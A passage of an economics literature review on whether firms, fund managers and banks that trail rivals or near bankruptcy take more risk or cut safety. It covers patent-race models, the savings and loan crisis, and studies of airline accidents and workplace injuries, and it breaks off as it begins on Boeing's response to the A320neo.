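Lee and colleagues examined how managers of American share funds were paid between 2000 and 2013. Many contracts provided a bonus if the fund beat a stated benchmark, such as a share index, but imposed no penalty if it fell short.

Under such a contract, extra risk is most valuable to a manager close to the benchmark. Suppose the bonus is proportional to how many points the fund beats the benchmark by. For a manager who is exactly level, raising the standard deviation of the remaining relative return from 5 to 10 points increases the average winning margin, counting shortfalls as zero, by 2.0 points. For a manager 10 points behind, it adds only 0.8, because even a successful gamble will often fall short. A manager 10 points ahead also gains 0.8, unlike the leader in a winner-take-all contest, because a bigger win brings a bigger bonus.

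The data matched this prediction. Managers near their benchmark at mid-year raised risk the most, and those without performance-based pay did not shift risk. Once Lee and colleagues accounted for distance from the benchmark, the incentive to attract new money had no significant effect. This suggests that managers respond more to their own contracts than to their company's fees. Similarly, Elton, Gruber and Blake (2003) found in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* that funds whose fees depended on performance took more risk than other funds, and increased it after performing poorly.

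Managers who had invested their own money in the fund, and so would bear part of any loss, shifted risk significantly less. Lee and colleagues estimate that this risk-shifting costs investors as a whole about $26 billion a year.

Fear of dismissal may no longer restrain managers who have almost no chance of keeping their jobs. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports a roughly U-shaped pattern, in which managers tend to increase their risk when they are far ahead of their peers and unlikely to lose their jobs, or far behind and likely to lose them anyway. Lee and colleagues also found that extremely poor performance went with more risk-taking, at least among the funds that raised their risk the most.

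Chen and colleagues found the opposite on average. The further behind a fund was, the more it cut its risk. Both findings could be true if most managers in serious trouble become cautious while a few take very large gambles, which economists call *gambling for resurrection*. Kempf and colleagues think such gambling makes sense mainly for managers who ignore what happens after they are fired, because a disastrous year could keep them from ever working in the industry again.

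## Patent races and industrial research

A company that falls behind in research can cancel the project and save the money, unlike a fund manager, who has to keep running the fund until the end of the year. Economists have studied the choice between continuing and quitting since the early 1980s, mostly through models of a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get little or nothing. In most of these models, firms decide how much to spend and whether to quit, but cannot choose a riskier project.

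### How a small lead can end a race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a firm that is behind will keep competing. In their first model, two firms, one of which starts slightly earlier, pay the same fixed amount for each year of research, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A firm with no rival would make a profit, but both firms lose money on average if neither ever quits.

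The later firm drops out immediately, however small the head start. This is surprising because discovery depends partly on luck, and a firm one week behind would win almost half the time. But in the early years, the chance of an immediate discovery is too small to cover the cost of research, so firms do it mainly to gain experience. With enough experience, a firm can expect to break even against a rival that never quits. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and will then stay in whatever happens. Its rival would still expect to lose money by continuing, so it quits. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one never starts.

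Economists call this *preemption*, meaning that a firm's lead is enough to keep its rival out. It happens in this model because the follower cannot *leapfrog* the leader. The follower might get lucky and make the discovery first, but it can never overtake the leader in experience and become the favourite.

Fudenberg and colleagues then made leapfrogging possible in two ways. One was to divide the research into two stages. The less experienced firm may finish the first stage sooner by chance, which makes it the favourite and can drive the former leader out of the race. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower quits at the start, competes until a certain date or competes throughout.

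The other was to let each firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can quit, take one step, or sprint, which means taking two steps at more than twice the cost of one. The table shows what firms do when the finish is close enough for two firms that are level to profit from sprinting all the way.

| Follower's deficit | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| None (level) | Sprints | Sprints |
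| One step | Quits or sprints | Takes one step or sprints |
| Two or more steps | Quits | Takes one step |

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and a sprint, which covers two steps, costs 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step while the follower sprints, they finish level and each has an even chance of the patent. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 60% of the time and sprints 40%, while the follower quits 60% of the time and sprints 40%. A sprint costs the follower 30 and gives it a 30% chance of winning 100, so the follower breaks even on average. The follower takes a chance on what the leader will do, but the research involves no luck.

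As the delay gets shorter, the follower gives up at smaller deficits, until any lead at all ends the race, because a leader who can see everything the follower does can stop it from catching up. Once the follower drops out, the leader slows to the cheaper pace. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, likewise found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

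A risky research method is another way to leapfrog, and it is what keeps the follower in Liu's race from quitting.

### Does the leader or the follower spend more?

Firms that stay in the race can still differ in how hard they try. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which progress depends partly on luck. In their model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a model of a two-stage patent race, in which both firms increase their research if the follower catches up.

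A simplified example shows why the leader has more reason to spend. Suppose the patent is worth 100, each stage takes a random time averaging one year, and each firm spends 20 a year on research. The leader has one stage left and the follower has two. After subtracting expected research costs, the leader's position is worth 60 and the follower's 10. If both firms had one stage left, each position would be worth 40. Finishing a stage therefore gains the leader 40, because it wins the patent and stops paying for research. The follower gains only 30, because it draws level but must keep paying for research in a close race. If research cost nothing, each would gain 25.

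This is a mild form of the discouragement effect, in which the follower continues but tries less hard. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, argued that it follows from an unrealistic assumption. In the earlier models, work within a stage has no lasting value until the firm completes the stage. In Doraszelski's model, a firm's knowledge keeps improving its chances:

rate of discovery = λ × current effort + γ × knowledge^ψ

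Here λ and γ measure how much current effort and accumulated knowledge contribute to discovery, and ψ determines how quickly the value of knowledge grows. Knowledge increases with effort and can fade as experienced staff leave. A firm that already knows a lot can reduce its effort because its past work may still produce the discovery, while a firm that knows little can't rely on past work and so may spend more.

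In one simulation, the leader starts with 1.5 times the level of knowledge that both firms approach in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more throughout and the gap narrows, which improves its chances. It wins 14% of the races that end almost immediately and about 28% of races overall.

Whether the follower spends more than the leader depends heavily on ψ. Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, setting aside a few percent because of numerical problems. When ψ was 1, so that each unit of knowledge added equally to the rate of discovery, the follower always spent more. When ψ was 2, so that doubling a firm's knowledge quadrupled its contribution to that rate, the follower spent more at every possible gap in only 13% of cases. In the other cases, the follower could spend less than the leader, typically until it had built up enough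 knowledge.

A very large prize may also make a rival's progress less discouraging. In one example, firms cut their spending as a rival's knowledge grew, but when the patent was worth 100 times as much, they raised it instead. A rival's progress makes the race likely to end soon, so higher spending doesn't have to last long.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, firms choose both how much to invest in research and how risky it is. The follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that take the same effort on average.

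Suppose the leader will finish in exactly one year. The follower can use a reliable method that takes two years, or an uncertain one that takes either six months or three and a half years, with equal odds. Both average two years, but only the uncertain method can win, and it does so half the time. If both cost the same per year, an economist could not tell from annual research budgets which one the follower had chosen.

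### Disk drives and mainframe computers

Doraszelski wrote that there were few studies of real research races, but he thought their findings fitted his model better than earlier models. One of the most direct studies is Lerner's (1997) *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, which examines makers of computer disk drives. The firm whose drives could store the most data in a given space could take customers from its rivals, according to *Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

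Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. The effect was weaker when firms made disk drives for their own computers or when many new firms were entering. In both situations, a firm may pay less attention to any particular rival, so the weaker effect supports the idea that firms were responding to their position in the race.

Leaders may also have innovated less because they had more to lose from replacing their own products. If a new drive would earn any firm $100 million, a newcomer would gain the full amount, but an established firm that would lose $60 million in earnings from its old drive would gain only $40 million. Igami (2013) estimated the size of this effect among disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms could innovate at lower cost than entrants and had good reason to keep entrants out, yet they adopted new technology later. Reluctance to compete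 with their own products explained at least 51% of the delay. Igami compared established firms with entrants, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Lerner's comparison. But the same reluctance could slow a leader and make a trailing firm look bold by comparison.

Changes of leadership also don't show that the firms behind tried harder. Gilbert, who also worked on the 1983 preemption paper, gives an example in a 2006 review of research on competition and innovation. An established firm faces eight potential competitors and invests twice as much as any one of them. It has only a 20% chance of making the next innovation, so a newcomer will probably take the lead even though the established firm tries hardest.

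In the disk drive industry, firms that were behind seem to have had a chance to overtake mainly when new kinds of drive appeared. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a racing model on the industry from 1977 to 1997 and found that leaders tended to stay ahead in mature generations of drives. Small firms were more likely to sell their own innovations when they pioneered a new generation. This fits the theory of leapfrogging, because experience with an old technology may help little in developing a new one.

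Evidence from makers of mainframes, the large computers used by governments and big companies, points the other way. *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D* (Khanna and Iansiti, 1997) uses fieldwork at every mainframe manufacturer in the world to study how far each firm tried to advance in each stage of a research project. Firms with larger market shares set more aggressive targets, as did firms with more resources. Aggressive targets are probably a better measure of risk-taking than counts of innovations, because firms are more likely to miss them.

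However, a firm with a large market share does not necessarily have a technical lead. Doraszelski describes a 1995 study in which Khanna measured how far makers of high-end computers were from the best technology available and found that firms that fell behind tried to catch up. The two findings are compatible if large firms sometimes fell behind technically and had the money to respond.

Established firms also don't seem to use research to keep rivals out as often as the theory of preemption suggests. Gilbert concludes that, with some exceptions, studies generally fail to find this behaviour. For example, Czarnitzki and Kraft found that German firms entering an industry invested more in research than established firms, which spent more on licences for other companies' technology. Buying a licence is much safer than trying to invent new technology.

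### When competition discourages innovation

If a firm is far enough behind, stronger competition may lead it to stop trying. Gilbert describes a 2004 study in which Aghion and colleagues examined British firms from 1987 to 1993, when privatisation, changes in merger policy and the European single market altered competition in many industries. They compared each industry's productivity with that of its American counterpart and measured innovation by patents.

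When foreign firms entered industries that were keeping up with the United States, British firms tended to innovate more. In industries that lagged behind, they did not, and sometimes innovated less. Aghion and colleagues argue that a firm close to the best technology can escape the new competition by innovating, while one far behind has little hope of doing so. If an innovation cut costs by 10%, a firm whose costs had matched the foreign entrant's would move ahead, but one whose costs had been 30% higher would still be behind and would also have paid for the research.

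Gilbert asks why the lagging firms could not leapfrog to the best technology instead. If they could, they might have the same reason as the follower in a two-stage race to keep competing. The study also measured the position of whole industries relative to the United States, so a firm in a lagging industry might still have led its British rivals.

The trailing firms in Lerner's study innovated more, while firms in Britain's lagging industries did not respond to new competition by innovating more. One possible explanation is that a small gap encourages firms to catch up and a large one discourages them. Similarly, weightlifters just outside the medals took more risk than those far down the ranking. But the studies of firms measured different kinds of gap in different industries, so comparing them is a weak test of this explanation.

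### Innovation, risk and safety

A firm can innovate more without taking more risk. A trailing firm might gamble on an untested idea, but it might also copy a design that the leader has already proved. Both could lead to a new product, and copying may be safer.

The usual measures of innovation, research spending and patents, cannot separate how hard a firm tries from how much risk it takes. A company with a large research budget may be running dozens of modest projects, while one with a small budget may have put all of it into a single project that is unlikely to succeed. Many researchers have nevertheless treated research spending as a sign of risk-taking, although Bromiley, Rau and Zhang (2017) point out in *Is R&D Risky?* that little evidence links it to how risky a firm is. Gilbert notes that most patents bring little or no commercial benefit, and that firms in industries such as semiconductors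 often file them for defensive purposes.

A better test would compare the projects that leading and trailing firms choose, judging them before their results are known. In drug development, for example, researchers could check whether companies that are behind are more likely to try untested kinds of treatment, after allowing for their size and funding. Khanna and Iansiti's study of research targets comes closest to this test, and it does not support the claim that weaker firms take more risks.

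None of these studies measured safety. A trailing firm might release a new product sooner by hiring more engineers or by testing less, and its patents and research budget would not reliably show which it had done.

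## Firms close to bankruptcy

If a company owes more than it can pay, its owners will lose the business unless something unusually good happens, so they may want to gamble even if they have no competitors. A company that has only fallen behind in research has more choices, because it can drop the project and may still earn good profits from its other products.

### How limited liability rewards a gamble

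*Limited liability* means that a company's owners are not responsible for its debts. If the company fails, they lose what they paid for their shares, and the lenders divide whatever is left. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard account of the conflict this creates between owners and lenders. Owners keep whatever remains after the firm repays its lenders, so a very good result benefits the owners, while a very bad one mostly hurts the lenders.

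Suppose a firm owes 100 and holds assets worth 90. It can keep the assets safe, or put them all into a project that pays 150 with a 30% chance and 40 with a 70% chance.

| | Value of assets | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds (30%) | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Gamble fails (70%) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 73 | 58 | 15 |

The gamble destroys 17 of value on average, but the owners expect to gain 15 because the lenders expect to lose 32. The owners would get nothing from the safe course, so they would accept almost any odds. Even if the chance of success were only 1%, they would expect to gain 0.5.

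Owners can have the same incentive before the firm is insolvent. Suppose the firm has assets of 110 and debts of 100, and can stake 90 of its assets on the same project. The owners are left with 10 if the firm plays safe and 21 on average if it gambles. In this example, they prefer to gamble if the firm's assets are below about 126.

Lenders can anticipate that owners may gamble when a firm is close to bankruptcy. Jensen and Meckling argued that lenders charge for this risk in advance, so owners pay for gambles they may be tempted to take later. If a new borrower has a one-in-five chance of reaching the position in the table, the temptation to gamble costs its lenders 6.4 on average, and they will want that much more in interest. A firm that can commit itself not to gamble can borrow at a lower interest rate, so its owners have a reason to accept restrictions in the loan contract.

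### The savings and loan crisis

This protection fails when lenders have no reason to care about the risk. The standard example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan associations took household deposits and lent most of the money as fixed-rate mortgages. A federal fund insured the deposits, so savers would be repaid even if an association failed. When interest rates soared around 1980, associations had to pay savers more, but the income from their old mortgages did not rise.

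By the end of 1982, 415 of the 3,287 federally insured savings and loan associations were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent ones in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The insurance fund had $6.3 billion, and many officials expected the problem to disappear when interest rates fell, so the government left most of them open.

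Regulators cut the capital that savings and loan associations had to hold (roughly, the owners' own stake) from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and changed the accounting rules in ways that made weak associations look stronger. Congress raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let associations lend property developers the full appraised value of a project.

The owners of an insolvent association were now in the position shown in the table. Unlike most firms close to failure, which struggle to borrow, an insolvent association could attract as many insured deposits as it wanted by offering a higher interest rate. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, the industry's assets grew by 56%, more than twice the rate at banks. Mortgages fell from 78% of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Associations put money into casinos, ski resorts and windmill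 farms, though the FDIC thinks high-risk property development loans were probably the main cause of later failures.

By the end of 1988, the insurance fund had a $75 billion deficit, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990). *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) counted 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995 and put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

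Gambling does not explain the whole difference between $25 billion and $153 billion. Curry and Shibut list other causes, including regional recessions and the 1986 withdrawal of tax benefits for commercial property. Waiting also helped some associations, because a sharp drop in interest rates returned many traditional ones to profit in 1983.

Some of the associations that took risks were not failing. Nearly 500 new ones opened between 1980 and 1986. Under the rules of the time, the owners of a new association could put in $2 million and control $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year. A fall of less than 0.2% in the value of those assets would have wiped out the owners' stake, and the insurance fund would have borne any further loss. These owners therefore had a strong incentive to gamble from the day they opened. The crisis is strong evidence that people take risks when someone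 else bears the loss, but weaker evidence that approaching failure makes them do so.

### Ownership and early intervention

Some savings and loan associations were owned by shareholders and others by their depositors. Depositor-owners had less to gain from a gamble because they couldn't sell shares at a profit if it succeeded. In *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, Esty (1997) found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned associations. Associations that converted from depositor to shareholder ownership also tended to move into riskier assets.

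Shareholder-owned associations grew from 21% of the industry in 1981 to 38% in 1986, when they held 64% of its assets. Some of the difference in risk may come from who bought them. Until 1982, federally chartered associations that had shareholders needed at least 400, and no individual could own more than 10% of the stock. After regulators dropped those limits, the FDIC writes, the industry attracted risk-takers, including property developers with serious conflicts of interest.

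In 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which gave regulators much less freedom to delay acting against weak banks. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must impose increasingly strict limits, such as limits on its growth. Once its tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to take it over or close it. The aim is to act while the bank still has some capital, since owners with nothing left have the strongest reason to gamble.

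A law that requires regulators to act when a firm's capital falls to a set level works only if the accounts are accurate. At the end of 1984, 695 savings and loans were insolvent when measured by tangible capital, which leaves out items such as goodwill, but only 71 were insolvent under the regulators' own accounting rules. Such a law would have missed most of the 695 if regulators had applied it using those rules.

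### What distressed companies do

Most companies borrow from lenders who have no government insurance and so have a reason to watch what happens to their money. Chen and Duchin note that the evidence on whether these companies gamble when they are in financial trouble is mixed, with well-known studies on both sides.

*Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) examines when companies invest. A healthy company usually has a reason to wait when the future is uncertain. Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal odds. A company that invests immediately gains 10 on average. One that can wait until it knows the project's value will invest only if it is 150, and gains 25 on average. If the project would be worth either 115 or 105, waiting gains nothing extra, because the company would invest in both cases. Greater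 uncertainty should therefore reduce investment, unless the owners want the risk.

In 40 years of data, Eisdorfer found that volatility increased investment by distressed firms, and that their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. The second result helps rule out the explanation that these firms had simply found good opportunities in turbulent times. But the evidence is indirect, because Eisdorfer inferred a taste for risk from the timing and value of investments and did not classify the projects themselves.

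Andrade and Kaplan (1998), in *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, studied 31 American companies that had borrowed heavily, mostly to finance buyouts, and then struggled to make their debt payments. Their businesses were generally still profitable, so debt was the main problem, and owners in that position should be especially tempted to gamble. Andrade and Kaplan estimated that distress cost these companies 10% to 20% of their value, but found no evidence that the companies had switched to riskier investments. Many cut investment instead. The sample is small, though, and companies chosen for buyouts tend to have steady businesses, which may offer few opportunities for a large gamble.

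Company pension funds provide another test. Anantharaman and Lee (2014) explain in *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy* that employees owed a fixed pension have a claim on the company much like a lender's. In the United States, a government-backed insurer covers many of the pensions that a failed company can't pay. A company in trouble could therefore fill its pension fund with shares and leave its employees and the insurer with much of the loss if the shares fell.

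Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that financially weaker companies took less risk with their pension investments. Companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans held more of their pension money in cash and government bonds, while stronger companies held more in shares. Individual companies also moved toward safer assets when their finances weakened and toward shares when their finances improved.

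*Risk shifting in pension investment* challenges this conclusion. A company that survives has to cover any shortfall in its pension fund, so the insurer bears the loss from a gamble only if the company fails while the fund is short of money. The study argues that shifting risk to the insurer benefits a company only when it is in distress and its plan is severely underfunded, and the results are consistent with companies doing so in that situation. It found less risk-shifting in the United Kingdom, where riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums. Both studies could be right if most troubled companies become cautious and only those in the worst position gamble.

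### Wells in unproven ground

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, measured investment risk more directly. An oil or gas company can drill development wells where it already knows there is something to extract, or exploratory wells somewhere new. Of the 12,574 exploratory wells that the 184 companies in the study drilled, 26.4% were unsuccessful, compared with 4.3% of their 88,277 development wells. The companies had to report how much they spent on each kind.

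Companies with more debt relative to their size explored less. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio lowered the share of investment going to exploration by 8.5% of its average. In years when a company's debt ratio was in the top quarter of the sample, the share was 21.6% lower. Companies that went bankrupt also cut back on exploration in the years before bankruptcy.

Cautious companies might be more willing to borrow. To allow for this, Gilje used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which suddenly raised companies' debts relative to their value. The affected companies reduced exploration compared with a control group. This is some of the best evidence against risk-shifting, because the accounts separate risky projects from safer ones before anyone knows how they will turn out. The main doubt is that exploration usually takes longer to produce income, so a company that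 needs cash quickly may prefer development wells even if it doesn't mind the risk.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) reached a different result by studying industrial companies struck by hurricanes, a source of financial trouble that managers had not caused. Moderately distressed companies shifted towards riskier and less valuable lines of business. According to an earlier version of the paper (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018), they did so by closing their safer and more valuable divisions, and unusually many of them then failed. Highly distressed companies did not make the same shift.

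### Why an incentive to gamble may not lead to gambling

Aretz and colleagues attribute the caution of the most distressed companies to their lenders. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet, such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or insist on changes in return for a waiver. A company in moderate trouble may still be free to take risks, but one in severe trouble has usually broken a covenant and has a lender watching it closely.

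Gilje also found that companies with bank loans and debts due soon cut exploration the most, as did those that had stricter or more numerous financial covenants before prices fell. The banks in the sample had not explicitly restricted exploration, so any influence they had was indirect. However, banks may demand the strictest covenants from borrowers they already distrust, and those borrowers might have had other reasons to cut back.

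Without a lender in control, companies close to bankruptcy could take more risk. *Financial distress and corporate risk management* (Purnanandam, 2008) models how much protection shareholders want a company to buy against events such as currency movements. In the model, more debt makes shareholders of moderately indebted companies want more protection, because they have a valuable business to preserve, but it makes shareholders of highly indebted companies want less.

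The law also affects whose interests managers serve. In 1991, a court in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, told directors of companies close to insolvency to consider lenders as well as shareholders. Becker and Strömberg found in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (2012) that risk fell afterwards at the affected companies. This suggests that some had been taking risks to benefit their shareholders, and that changing directors' duties was enough to reduce those risks.

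The owners in the 90-and-100 example gamble because the safe course leaves them with nothing. Real owners can often negotiate with their lenders, who may agree to cancel some of the debt and leave them a small stake because bankruptcy is slow and expensive. If that stake were worth 16, the owners would turn down a gamble worth 15. Owners may also avoid gambling because they expect to borrow again, and a reputation for protecting lenders' money will get them better terms. The savings and loans had less need of that reputation because their insured depositors didn't demand it.

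Managers usually make these decisions, and they may have more to lose than shareholders who own shares in many companies. In *Management Turnover and Financial Distress* (1989), Gilson found that 52% of distressed companies replaced at least one senior manager in any given year. Those who left did not work for another exchange-listed company for at least three years. A manager who hopes to avoid this has a reason to avoid risk, but that reason disappears once dismissal is certain, as it may for fund managers.

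### Psychological explanations

All these explanations assume that owners and managers weigh up possible gains and losses. *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that a threat changes how people and organisations make decisions. They consider less information, fall back on familiar habits and concentrate authority at the top, a response the paper called *threat rigidity*.

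On this account, a company in trouble is less likely to try something new. That would fit the oil companies that returned to known fields and the companies in Andrade and Kaplan's sample that cut investment. But Gilje found that companies were most cautious when their covenants were strictest, which pressure from lenders explains more easily than a general reaction to danger does.

Rigid behaviour can be risky. A savings and loan that kept making fixed-rate mortgages while interest rates climbed, for example, would have been taking a very large risk.

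In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention*, March and Shapira (1992) proposed a model in which trouble can make the same person bolder or more cautious, depending on whether they are thinking about a target or about survival. In the model, people who are thinking about a target take more risk the further below it they are, while people who are thinking about survival take less risk the closer they are to the level of resources below which the organisation cannot survive.

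Suppose a company has reserves of 10, a target of 20, and fails if its reserves fall below zero. If next year's change in reserves is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the company has a 2.3% chance of reaching the target and a 2.3% chance of failing. If the standard deviation is 20, both chances are 30.9%. A manager who thinks only about the target will therefore prefer the higher standard deviation, unlike one who thinks only about survival.

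This explanation fits the 1980 survey of managers, many of whom turned cautious when the possible losses were ruinous. It could also explain why studies of distressed companies disagree. But it can fit almost any result, because one can always say afterwards that managers who gambled were thinking about the target and those who didn't were thinking about survival. A proper test would have to measure what managers were paying attention to before they chose.

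### A fixed bar and a moving rival

Being close to bankruptcy differs from being behind because the firm's target, the amount it owes, is fixed. A trailing competitor has to overtake a rival who may improve, get worse or respond to its moves.

A trailing competitor benefits when its rival has bad luck, which is why the leader in an earlier example raised the trailing player's chance of winning by gambling independently. A rival's bad luck does not reduce a distressed firm's debts, so the firm depends more on its own gamble.

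In Cabral's research race, the leader tries to block a trailing firm's gamble by copying it. Nobody can block a distressed firm's gamble this way, because the firm can benefit even from a risk that everyone shares. One property boom could have rescued hundreds of insolvent savings and loans together, but a trailing firm gains no ground from a boom if the leader owns the same kind of property.

A firm can also trail its competitors without being close to bankruptcy, or be close to bankruptcy without trailing. The largest company in an industry may be insolvent because it borrowed too much, while the third-largest may have plenty of cash and no debt. If the third-largest gambles and loses, its own shareholders bear the loss, so limited liability gives it little reason to take the risk. The savings and loan crisis is a better guide to a trailing firm's behavior if the firm is also running out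 of money, or if finishing second would leave its owners with almost nothing. Even then, the losses in these studies were financial. A firm willing to lose a lender's money may not be willing to risk accidents, and accidents at firms short of money can have other causes.

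## Safety under commercial pressure: airlines, factories, aircraft and driverless cars

American airlines must disclose their financial results, and the government records their accidents, so researchers can check whether financially weak airlines are less safe. Factories and mines have similar injury records. Studies of these records cover many companies, but they measure how much money a company has or makes, not whether it is behind a rival. Two of the best-documented cases of companies trying to catch up with a rival are Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's driverless car.

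### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs, with its accidents the following year. Accidents were events that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Rose allowed for flight length, foreign routes, experience, the harsh conditions in Alaska and anything that changed for all airlines at once.

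Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of 1981 to 1986, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer in every four million flights. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because some airlines had managers who were better at both profits and safety.

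The estimated effect was two to three times as large for the smaller airlines in the sample. There was no clear effect for the largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely.

Rose compared airlines operating in the same year, so a low margin partly reflects doing worse than competitors. But airlines are not in a race that only one can win, and an unprofitable airline may spend less on maintenance because it can't afford more, whatever its rivals are doing.

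A later study by Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. Lee and colleagues also found that fund managers took the most risk when they were close to their benchmark. An airline just short of its target may be able to reach it with a small saving on safety, which would be little use to an airline far below.

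If Madsen is right, a study that looks for a straight-line relationship could find that low profits make airlines either more dangerous or safer, depending on how many of the airlines in its sample were above their targets. Earlier studies did conflict in this way.

Less profitable airlines can also be more careful. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of how airlines worldwide responded to an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for those with high profits. The less profitable airlines were also more likely to replace the aircraft they sold with models considered more reliable. The researchers think prosperous airlines reacted less because they could survive a scandal. They accept that safety records tend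 to get worse when profits are low, and suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records for about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The data covered 2002 to 2009, and nearly 8,000 of the workplaces appeared more than once, so the researchers could follow those over time.

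When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher, or about 22 cents more for each dollar of assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. At an average workplace, that would mean about 4.4 injuries a year for every 100 workers instead of 4.1. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Injuries were related to a company's past debt but not to its future debt, which suggests that the cost of injuries did not drive companies into debt.

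Something else might still have raised both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004, the government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, and companies with a lot of debt falling due had to find the money elsewhere.
- Large swings in the price of oil changed how much cash oil companies could put into their other businesses.

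In all three cases, injuries fell when companies gained cash or rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. They scaled up these estimates from smaller observed changes, such as the fall of about 2.4% associated with the tax holiday.

Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covered only 19 companies. In the credit crisis test, injuries at the hardest-hit companies were already following a different trend from those at other companies before the crisis. The tax holiday test is the most convincing of the three, but when the researchers compared workplaces only within the same industry, the holiday's effect was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

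A company may cut safety spending because it is short of cash, rather than as a gamble on winning something. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, through higher wages for dangerous work, lost production and other expenses. If $50,000 of training would prevent one injury, skipping it costs more than it saves. A company that can't raise $50,000 may skip it anyway, much as someone short of money may take out an expensive loan.

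Other studies that Cohn and Wardlaw describe mostly agree with theirs. Nie and Zhao (2015) found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Limited liability gives the owners of such airlines the strongest reason to take risks. Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and a company can cut back in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

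Pressure from lenders can also make workplaces more dangerous. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse when companies broke the conditions of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs. In Gilje's study of oil companies, however, those with strict loan conditions cut back most on risky exploration. Pressure from lenders may therefore make a company more cautious with money but less careful with its workers, so evidence about one kind of risk may not apply to the other.

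Companies can also cut corners because business is unusually good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that rising metal prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules at American metal mines. When prices are high, an hour spent on a safety check costs the mine more in lost production. Events that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries, which supports Cohn and Wardlaw's finding.

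### Boeing and the A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on its competing aircraft, the 737, and would design a new small aircraft instead.

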